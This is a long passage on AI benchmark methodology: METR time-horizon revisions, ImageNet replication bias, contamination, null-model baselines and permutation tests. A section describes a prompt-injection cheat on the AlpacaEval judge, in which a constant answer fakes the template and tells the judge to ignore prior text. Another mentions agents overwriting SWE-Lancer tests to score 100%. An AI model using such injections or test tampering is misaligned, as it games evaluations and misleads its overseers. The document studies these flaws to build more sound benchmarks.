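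Most of the new estimates lie within the old 95% intervals, which are wide. The November GPT-4 is an exception, because its new estimate is outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The old intervals describe how far an estimate would move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a change can be well inside the old interval and still be larger than one would expect from this revision.

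### Separating the software from the tasks

When METR changed the tasks, it also switched its evaluation software from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Either change could have moved the estimates, so METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three models on the new tasks with both. These three models have a horizon, in minutes, for every combination of tasks and software.

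| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the new software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. The results for o3 support this, since the new tasks raised its horizon under both programs, while the new software lowered it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. But GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 5, and the software seems to explain about as much of that drop as the tasks do. On the old tasks, both GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them.

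The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gives the clearest evidence of the new tasks' effect. METR ran it on those tasks with the old software, shortly before the model was due to become unavailable, so the change of software can't have caused any of its 35% fall.

### What METR has revised since

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised large values of β. The penalty made every curve too shallow and overstated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, even though the tasks and answers were unchanged. METR still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. In May, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current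 suite.

Shortly before the January revision, a researcher at METR argued that the important result was the long-run slope of the trend, not one model's exact horizon. The revision substantially changed the slope since 2023, but not the slope since 2019. The figures of 165 and 131 days describe largely the same models, so the difference doesn't mean that progress sped up between the two reports.

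In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their update is less of a like-for-like replacement than the January one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation.

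### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. By 2019 they had tested so many models on the same images that the best scores might have reflected years of tuning to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure closely, taking Flickr photographs from a similar period and paying online workers to check the labels. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

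Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table lists some of the results, starting with the weakest model in each benchmark, and also gives each drop in log-odds.

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
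| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1.06 |

On ImageNet, replacing the test images lowered the models' scores by similar amounts, so the effect is close to a purely additive draw term. The models kept nearly the same order, though PNASNet, the original leader, fell to third. Data noise can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by about a point at most.

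Recht and colleagues divided the remaining drop into an *adaptivity gap*, caused by tuning models to the old images, and a *distribution gap*, caused by differences between the old and new images. They reasoned that tuning should have made later models lose more, because those models had benefited from more of it. But each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only their easiest candidate images.

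The conclusion is probably right for ImageNet, but the argument from the slope depends on whether accuracy is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The best CIFAR-10 model lost far fewer points than the oldest one, but more in log-odds. A model at 98% tends to lose few points when the images get harder, whether or not its developers tuned it to the old images.

### How noisy selection made the images harder

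Recht and colleagues meant the new images to be as hard as the old ones, so they matched the two sets on *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agree that an image shows the object in its label. Models do better on images with a high selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching had introduced a bias.

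Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured frequency was a rough estimate of the true one. Suppose every image is either clear or unclear, and that 90% of all workers would accept a clear one and 50% an unclear one. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 old test images are clear, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them, but only 200 of 1,000 new candidates from Flickr are.

Ten workers now judge every image, and we look at the images that exactly eight of them accept. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of this result and an unclear one has a 4.4% chance.

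| | Clear images with 8 of 10 | Unclear images with 8 of 10 | Average true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test images | 155 | 9 | 88% |
| New candidates | 39 | 35 | 71% |

Nearly half of the new images in these groups are unclear ones that their ten workers overrated by chance. An evaluator who pairs old and new images from these groups will still think they match perfectly, since all of them scored 80%. The bias comes from selecting on the score, even though the workers' errors are not biased in either direction, because the candidate pool contains many more unclear images that can be overrated.

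Engstrom and colleagues compare this to pairing fair coins with two-headed ones by their flip records. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. These have the same record as the two-headed coins, but each has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

They also derived a formula for a simple case. Let the true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the old test set and a Beta(α, β) distribution in the candidate pool, and let n workers judge each image. (This β is unrelated to the one in METR's curve.) After matching, the new test set is a mixture:

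**new set = [n/(n + α + β)] × old test distribution + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] × candidate pool**

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set behaves like unfiltered candidates. Forty workers would reduce that to 9%, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the real effect by having 40 new workers judge each image. Recht and colleagues had recorded average frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones, while the second study found 85.2% and 80.7%. Both averages were higher, probably because the second study screened its workers, but the old images now had the higher average. The bias was present in the original data too. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

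They then estimated how accurate the models would be on new images with the same true frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that accounted for this noise reduced the gap to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01, so the later models no longer had a clear advantage on the new images. The remaining gap could come from tuning, differences among workers or other changes in the images.

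Any benchmark maker who matches new items to old ones on a noisy measure of difficulty can run into this problem. It also affects METR's long tasks. Some tasks have long recorded times only because someone overestimated them or the people who tried them were slow, so the longest recorded times are probably too long on average. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a strong early 2026 model, by 25 to 40%, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

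### Fresh mathematics problems

For language models, the best-known replacements are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2024 the data company Scale AI commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little or no drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised those problems.

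*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and automatically generated 50 versions of the 100-question test with different names and numbers. One model's best and worst scores differed by about 12 points and another's by about 15. Ordinary noise could produce gaps this large, so they are not necessarily a sign of fragile reasoning. With 100 independent questions and 80% accuracy, scores have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be 18 points apart. The more interesting result is that most models scored lower on average with the new numbers than on the original questions, although the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder.

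Those models are now old, and later studies use harder problems. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) rewrote 279 difficult competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. The changes were meant to detect models that apply a memorised method, but the scores may have fallen simply because the new problems are harder. *MathArena* (2025) instead tests models on new competitions soon after they take place. It reported strong signs that models had been trained on problems from the 2024 AIME competition.

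### Harder questions or leaked ones

When a model does worse on new questions, the old ones may have leaked into its training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Its developers may also have trained it on similar questions to prepare it for the test. Both are facts about the model rather than effects of the test draw, and the new score corrects an old one that was too high.

For model f, one can write the drop in log-odds as

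**drop = D + L_f**

where D is the extra difficulty of the new items and L_f is the help that the model got from leaks or practice on the old ones. One model's scores give only the sum. But an anchor whose training ended before the old items appeared can't have seen them, so its L_f should be zero and its drop is an estimate of D.

Suppose that when the questions are replaced, an old model's score falls from 50% to 44% and a new model's from 80% to 68%. The old model's log-odds fall by 0.24. The same fall would take the new model from 80% to about 76%, so harder questions explain 4 points of its drop, and leaks or practice may explain the other 8.

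ImageNet has no perfect anchor, because every model tested on it learned from its training images. The closest is the Fisher vector method, which predates modern neural networks on this benchmark and went through less of the later competition. It lost 11.0 points and the best model lost 10.7, so tuning can explain little of the drop. In GSM1k, the strong models whose scores held steady play a similar role. If the new problems had been much harder, those models should have lost accuracy too, although a model that solves nearly every problem might not have.

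METR's revision also provides a way to check for leaked tasks. Both GPT-4 versions date from 2023, before METR released its first time-horizon estimates in March 2025. If the old tasks had leaked, newer models' horizons would have been inflated on the old suite and fallen the most on the new one. Their horizons rose instead, so leaks of the old tasks can't explain the revision.

The same case shows how anchors can fail. The calculation assumes that new items are harder by the same amount for every model. An evaluator who saw GPT-4's score fall would have expected GPT-5's to fall too, and GPT-5's 55% rise would then imply that leaks had *lowered* its score on the old suite. The calculation treats any model-by-draw interaction as leakage, and an evaluator can't detect this error with a single anchor. Several anchors of different strengths would help, because they should agree if D is the same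 for all of them.

Old models can be poor anchors for other reasons. A model that guesses on both tests will show no drop, however much harder the new items are. Others are no longer available, or need so many changes to work with current software that the comparison loses its value. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly for these reasons. An item can also be older than its benchmark, for example if the makers took it from an existing exam, so even an early model may have seen it.

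An evaluator without an anchor can compare public items with private ones in the same test. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR recalculated models' time horizons without them, most estimates changed by 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7.

Nearly all of that difference, which could suggest a leak, came from a few public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, while its predecessor never did. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The model is also unusually good at other tasks of this kind, which involve making something run faster or better. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Public and private tasks can differ in kind, so this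 comparison has the same weakness as an anchor.

### Giving every model the same practice

Practice is harder to detect than a leak because the developer never has to copy a test question. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) therefore tried to equalise practice across models. They took 61 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it further on that benchmark's training questions and selected the best version using separate questions. They then scored that version on the test.

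Without the extra training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models (Kendall's τ) was 0.52. With it, the average rose to 0.76, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, which supposedly measure the same skill, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a question-answering test, had ranked the models very differently from the other benchmarks, but its average agreement with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

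A single underlying factor explained 70% of the variation across all the scores before the extra training and 86% after it. Much of what had looked like a difference in specific skills therefore disappeared once the models had equal preparation. If each benchmark counts as a draw, this means the model-by-draw interaction in the score equation shrank.

The extra training itself might have made the models more alike. To check this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked the models, before any extra training, by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in their original training. For models without instruction training, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (0.78), so the later rankings seem to reflect something the models already had. For models with instruction training, the agreement was only 0.51.

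Some of the improvement may have causes other than unequal practice. Training on a benchmark's questions also teaches a model the expected answer format, which could remove some of the prompt and grading effects described earlier. The choice of benchmarks may also have helped, since the researchers excluded six, partly because of problems such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

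The method can't undo a leak of the test questions themselves, because a model that has memorised the answers will still have them after the extra training. It also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which some companies don't offer. It measures how good a model can become with preparation, which is useful to someone who plans to adapt the model. Someone who will use the model as it is still needs the ordinary score.

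## Scoring systems that have no skill

Unlike the real models in the experiments so far, a null model has none of the ability under test, so its score must come from something else, such as luck, the mix of questions, the grading or the software around the model. A real model's score of 40% means little until we know whether a null model would get 2% or 38% on the same items.

### Types of null model

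Each type of null model tests one explanation for a score.

| Null model | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random guesser | Luck, given the number of items and options |
| Constant answer | One answer is right unusually often, or the judge likes it whatever the question |
| Empty submission or do-nothing agent | The grading counts inaction as success |
| System that sees only part of each item | That part gives the answer away |
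| Script with no language model | The surrounding software does the work |

Some fields have their own null models, such as a network with randomised weights or a forecaster that copies the market price. If a null model scores near zero, the explanation it tests can't account for a real model's high score. If it scores well, that explanation is possible, but the real model's score may still reflect skill.

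Systems that see only part of each item need the most care, because they are often properly trained models. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues reported in 2018 that a simple classifier shown only the second sentence was right on about 67% of SNLI, a standard data set for this task, where guessing gets about a third. The people who wrote the second sentences often used words like "nobody" to write contradictions, and the classifier learned such habits. A model could therefore score about 67% on SNLI without comparing the sentences, though this doesn't prove that models shown both sentences rely on the same clues.

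### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench tests agents that handle requests from the customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grading program checks the final state of the database, which in these cases should be unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that returns empty responses passes every one of these tasks, although it can't look anything up or interpret a ticket rule. It passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks, so it ranked below an agent that did nothing.

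The GPT-4o agent's score doesn't show that it had no skill. With 100 tasks, it might have passed 35 of the 62 solvable ones and none of the 38 impossible ones, or 35 of the impossible ones and none of the solvable ones. Subtracting the floor from its score gives −3% in both cases, so the evaluator has to report results on solvable and impossible tasks separately. Subtraction is easier to justify for guessing on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will score 20% plus a quarter of 80%, or 40%, and the evaluator can recover the 20% from that score. This calculation assumes that the model never narrows the options before guessing.

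τ-bench also had a second loophole. For 2% of the airline tasks, the program only searched the agent's reply for text copied from the database. An agent that changed nothing and printed the whole database would have passed 40% of the airline tasks.

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report an even worse case from their own work. Their agent translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and one of their measures compared the printed output of the original and translated code. It gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity score of 1. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code in their test set, so an empty translation got a perfect score on those 11. An empty translation also beat the real agent on every headline measure they had published by then.

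Another of these measures counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking the references inside it, so about 78% of the passes proved nothing. On this measure, the agent's translations scored about 6 points lower than human-written ones. When Grynets and colleagues counted only the passes that required PostgreSQL to resolve the references, the gap shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

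They now require a reference agent to beat the null agent on any headline measure. They also won't tune prompts against a measure that fails this check, since the tuning could teach a model to hide its code inside functions. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it requires only some positive margin, so a measure on which the null agent scores 60% and the reference agent 65% would pass.

A rule-based script with no language model can show whether the software around a model, its scaffold, is doing the model's work, which a do-nothing agent can't. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran such a script on their benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent's task is to download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the clean data. The script scored 96.8, and two frontier models each scored 97.5.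 The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results for every model, which left the model with almost nothing to do.

The grading had a separate fault. It checked a submission's format and metadata but never compared its records with the correct ones. An empty data file with tidy metadata scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. When only the grading was fixed, all the models still tied because the scaffold did the work for them. The grader still scored the differences between models wrongly if only the scaffold was fixed. After both repairs, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. Part of that range simply reflects that models now had to write out every record themselves, and the weakest ones couldn't.

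An agent benchmark can avoid this floor. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 online services, such as email and calendars, and tests agents on errands across them. A baseline agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools passed 0 of 397 tasks. The best real agent passed 70%, so inaction explains none of that score. Yang and colleagues found no reports of such a baseline for any of the five most similar benchmarks.

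### A constant answer that fooled the judge

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each of a model's answers with one from GPT-4. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) submitted a null model, which gave the same answer to every instruction. Its win rate was 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for answer length, while the best verified real model had reached 57.5%.

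Zheng and colleagues wrote the constant answer specifically to fool this judge. AlpacaEval pastes the two answers into a template that the judge reads. The constant answer contained symbols that seemed to close its part of the template, followed by an order to ignore everything above. It then supplied a fake instruction to output nothing, with two empty answers. The judge apparently treated these as the real material. When the answers were identical, it tended to pick the first, which the fake template labeled as the cheating system's. This text alone had a win rate of 76.8%. To reach 86.5%, Zheng and colleagues added a string of nonsense characters, which they found by random search using ten instructions from another data set, so they didn't need to see AlpacaEval's own instructions.

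The length correction, which is meant to stop models from winning with long answers, raised the cheating answer's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because that answer was short.

Before this, Zheng and colleagues had tried plain constant answers that praised themselves or told the judge to choose them. The examples they give had win rates between 0.0% and 0.6%, so AlpacaEval's natural floor is very low. Someone who sets out to cheat could get 86.5% with this judge, a version of GPT-4 from 2023. A model entered honestly would hardly produce such text by accident, so the result is no reason to discount its score.

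### Why the floor changes with the draw

The do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks, though it behaved identically on both, so its score depends only on which tasks are in the set. The mix of tasks can also change how real agents rank. In this invented example, agent A is better at refusing impossible requests and agent B is better at solving possible ones.

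| Agent | Solvable tasks passed | Impossible tasks passed | Score if 38% are impossible | Score if 6% are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 65% | 52% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 100% | 38% | 6% |

A leads by 9 points on the first mix and trails by 7 on the second. Changing the share of impossible tasks creates a model-by-draw interaction in the score equation.

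This share can vary by chance. If 38% of all possible tasks are impossible and a benchmark maker draws 50 at random, the floor has a standard deviation of 6.9 points and will usually be between 25% and 51%. An evaluator should therefore run the null model on the same items as the real models, since a floor from an earlier version of the benchmark may be badly out of date.

The balance of correct answers has a similar effect, but only on some null models. A program that picks uniformly between "yes" and "no" has an expected score of 50%, whatever share of the correct answers is "yes". Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove the equivalent result for any number of options in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*. A program that always answers "yes" scores exactly the share of correct answers that are "yes". If that share is 70%, a model that scores 68% is 18 points above the random guesser's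 expected score but 2 points below the program that always answers "yes". One remedy is to average the accuracy on "yes" items and the accuracy on "no" items, which gives any constant answer a score of 50%.

A guesser's expected score is the same for any number of items, but individual scores vary more when there are fewer items. On four-option questions, the standard deviation is 7.9 percentage points with 30 items and 1.4 with 1,000.

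### The floor of calibration error

Some measures have a floor above zero because they count chance deviations in either direction as errors. Calibration error is a common example. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. To measure this, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

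**calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|**

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a calibration error above the ideal of zero. Suppose it gives 20 answers at 85% confidence. On average, 17 will be right, but on a given test the number could easily be 15 or 19. Either result adds to the error because the formula uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so high accuracy in one bin can't offset low accuracy in another.

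The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If a bin has n_b answers at confidence c, chance produces an average gap of roughly

**0.8 × √(c(1 − c)/n_b)**

A perfectly calibrated model that spreads its answers evenly over ten confidence levels, from 5% to 95%, will show an average calibration error of about 7 points with 200 answers in total. The error is about 3 points with 1,000 answers and about 1 point with 10,000. Narrower bins increase this error because each bin holds fewer answers.

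The floor also depends on how confident the model is. A perfectly calibrated model that gives all 200 answers at 99% confidence has a floor of only about half a point. So of two perfectly calibrated models, the one with more varied confidence will look worse on a short test, and will look worse again on almost every new draw of the same size.

An evaluator can simulate the floor for a particular model in a few steps:

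1. Keep the confidence that the model gave for each answer.
2. Mark each answer as right or wrong at random, with the chance of "right" equal to that confidence.
3. Calculate the calibration error of these invented marks, using the same bins.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a few thousand times.

The simulated marks come from a system that is perfectly calibrated by construction. Their average calibration error is the floor, and a real error larger than 95% of the simulated errors is evidence of poor calibration. Subtracting the floor from the real error usually overcorrects, because noise adds almost nothing to the error in bins where the model is badly calibrated. If the model is truly 20 points overconfident in a bin, for example, chance makes the measured gap larger about as often as it makes it smaller.

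### The best of many guessers

Someone who tries ten prompts and reports the best should compare the result with the best of ten guessers. Let F(k) be the chance that one guesser gets k or fewer of n items right. The best of t independent guessers gets k or fewer right only if all of them do, so

**chance that the best of t guessers gets k or fewer right = F(k)^t**

**expected best score = [(1 − F(0)^t) + (1 − F(1)^t) + … + (1 − F(n − 1)^t)]/n**

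Yauney and Mimno propose replacing the usual baseline with this expected best score. On 30 questions with four options each, one guesser gets 7.5 right on average, while the best of ten guessers averages 11.3.

| Guessers tried | Expected best score, 30 items | Expected best score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 26.2% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 27.1% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 28.5% |

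Picking the best of ten results affects significance even more. A single guesser has a 5% chance of getting 12 or more of the 30 questions right, so a model with 12 right answers looks as if it has probably learned something. But the best of ten guessers has a 41% chance of reaching 12. To bring that chance below 5%, the threshold would have to rise to 15 right answers, or 50%.

Yauney and Mimno tested how often the stronger baseline changes a conclusion. They ran six small, heavily compressed language models on 16 tasks with at most 200 items each, choosing the best-scoring of up to 200 sets of worked examples for the prompt. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above the ordinary chance level, but 56 of those 255 (22%) were no higher than the best score expected from the same number of random guessers. Five of the 16 tasks accounted for 51 of the 56.

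This mistake is less likely with stronger models and shorter searches. Yauney and Mimno also re-examined two early experiments on prompt wording. In the one by Mizrahi and colleagues, which tried ten paraphrases per task, 3% to 6% of the above-chance results fell below the stronger baseline. In the one by Sclar and colleagues, which used 320 formats and 1,000 items per task, 10% did.

They then set aside a quarter of each task and tested whether either baseline could predict how the winning prompts would do on these new items. Beating the ordinary baseline correctly predicted above-chance performance 82% of the time, and beating the stronger one did so 79% of the time. But always predicting success would have been right 73% of the time, because that is how often the winning prompts beat chance on the new items. The ordinary baseline nearly always predicted success, so it produced many false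 alarms. The area under the ROC curve, which accounts for both false alarms and missed successes and is 0.5 for chance predictions, was 0.67 for the ordinary baseline and 0.80 for the stronger one.

The formula assumes that the guessers are independent. Ten prompts given to one model usually produce overlapping answers, so they offer fewer chances to get lucky than ten independent guessers, and the stronger baseline is somewhat too strict. If the evaluator scores the chosen prompt on items that weren't used to choose it, the ordinary 25% baseline applies again.

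Picking the best seed inflates the scores of skilled models in the same way. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is expected to score 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A single AIME run has a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points, so the expected gain is 6 to 11 points with no change to the model.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can make the same kind of selection before they publish. On Chatbot Arena, some companies privately tested several versions of a model and released only one score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and Messing used that number to estimate how much such selection could raise a score.

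Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Any difference between identical entries is noise, so this pair works as a null model for gaps on the leaderboard. The 17-point gap is unremarkable because each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 for one score and 15 for the difference. With that much noise, publishing the better of two identical entries raises the published score by 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 raises it by about 22.

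They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may be real.

How much companies gained in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the gain, but reports it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated 50 identical submissions and found negligible differences between their scores. It also objects that the original simulation only draws scores from a bell curve, so the result depends entirely on the width chosen for the curve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its method differently, as generating votes and fitting the site's rating model to them.

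The two simulations also measure different things. Identical variants differ only by noise, which becomes small after many votes. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly legitimate. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The variant with the best observed score will be about 34 points above the average variant, an advantage that a rival submitting a single variant doesn't get. About 27 of those points are real and would reappear in a fresh test, while the other 7 are luck.

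LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every company may test several variants and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. This is true of the part due to luck. If a company chooses a variant after 2,000 votes and the site then collects 18,000 more, the 7 points shrink to 0.7. The other 27 remain, and the press may report a ranking long before the new votes come in. LMArena's policy also marks scores if more than ten models were tested in parallel before release. Publishing the number of variants would serve readers better, because they could then work out the size of the effect.

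### What a low floor leaves open

A null model can only expose faults it happens to exploit. Plain constant answers won less than 1% on AlpacaEval, and an evaluator who stopped there would have thought the judge was hard to fool. On ComtradeBench, the empty file revealed part of the grading fault, but only the invented records showed that the grading ignored the data completely. An agent that does nothing would also have missed the fault in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The benchmark let agents overwrite its test files, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without doing any of the jobs.

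A do-nothing agent also never submits work that is plausible but wrong, so it can't test whether a benchmark would accept such work. It passed none of MultiVerse's 397 tasks, which suggests that fewer than 1% of similar tasks would pass an agent that does nothing. But when people reviewed 200 attempts by real agents, they found that errors by the AI judges had changed the outcome of eight, including six failures that the benchmark had counted as successes. Correcting all eight would have lowered the sample's success rate from 44% to 42%. The null models in this section also wouldn't detect a model that has memorised leaked answers, because it would score higher than all of them.

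A null model also can't show whether correct solutions would pass, because a do-nothing agent fails broken tasks as well as working ones. In the work by Grynets and colleagues, the human-written translations loaded on a clean database in only 36% of cases when tested one at a time, so a perfect agent could have looked mediocre. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks were broken because websites had changed since its release, which lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points. To find broken tasks, evaluators have to submit solutions they know are correct and check whether they pass. MultiVerse required such a solution for every task.

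An empty answer sheet can score 0% on a benchmark and the answer key 100%, even if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. This would happen with a spelling test labelled as a test of reasoning.

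## Shuffling what should matter

The null models in the previous section have different answer patterns from the model being tested. Random guessing, for example, is a poor baseline for a model that picks C far more often than any other option, because that bias can raise or lower its score without any skill. A shuffled control avoids this problem by keeping the model's answers, including its bias toward C, and rescoring them after randomly breaking one link, such as which answer goes with which question.

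### The permutation test

One shuffled score is partly luck, so evaluators repeat the shuffle many times. This is called a *permutation test*:

1. Choose the link to break, and score the model in the ordinary way.
2. Shuffle that link at random and score the model again by the same rules.
3. Repeat the second step until there are B shuffled scores.
4. Calculate the p-value:

**p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(1 + B)**

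If B is 999 and 12 of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. A result this extreme would be rare if the link made no difference.

The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real arrangement is one of the possible shuffles. If the link makes no difference, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Without the added 1, an evaluator who ran 20 shuffles and saw no higher score would report p = 0, which 20 shuffles can't justify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings about the inner workings of neural networks, uses the same formula and notes that it limits false positives for any B. The number of shuffles only determines the smallest possible p, which is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

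If an evaluator selected the real score from several, every shuffle has to repeat that selection. For example, if the score came from the best of ten prompts, each shuffle must score all ten sets of answers against the same shuffled key and keep the highest. This corrects for the selection, as Yauney and Mimno's formula for the best of many guessers does, but unlike their formula it also accounts for overlap between the ten sets of answers.

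### A lopsided answer key

Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question. It answers C 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time. C is correct on 40% of the items and each other option on 20%. If the evaluator shuffles the answer key, the model's C answers will match a C in the key 40% of the time, and its other answers will match 20% of the time. The expected score is

**0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34**

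The model's real score is 36%. Compared with the 25% that a random guesser would get, it seems to have 11 points of skill. But 34 of its 36 points would remain if its answers had nothing to do with the questions, so the score shows only 2 points of skill. (A program that always answers C would get 40%.)

Even those 2 points may be luck. With 200 items, the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and p is about 0.25. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation is 1.1 points and p is about 0.04. The result would look highly significant against the 25% baseline at either size.

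Now suppose the benchmark's makers draw a new item set in which each option is correct equally often. The shuffled level falls to 25%, because every answer now has a one in four chance of matching. In the table, the first model is assumed to still gain 2 points from the questions, and a second model, which spreads its answers evenly, gains 5.

| Item set | Favours C: shuffled level | Favours C: real score | Even answers: shuffled level | Even answers: real score |
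|---|---|---|---|---|
| C correct on 40% | 34% | 36% | 25% | 30% |
| Balanced key | 25% | 27% | 25% | 30% |

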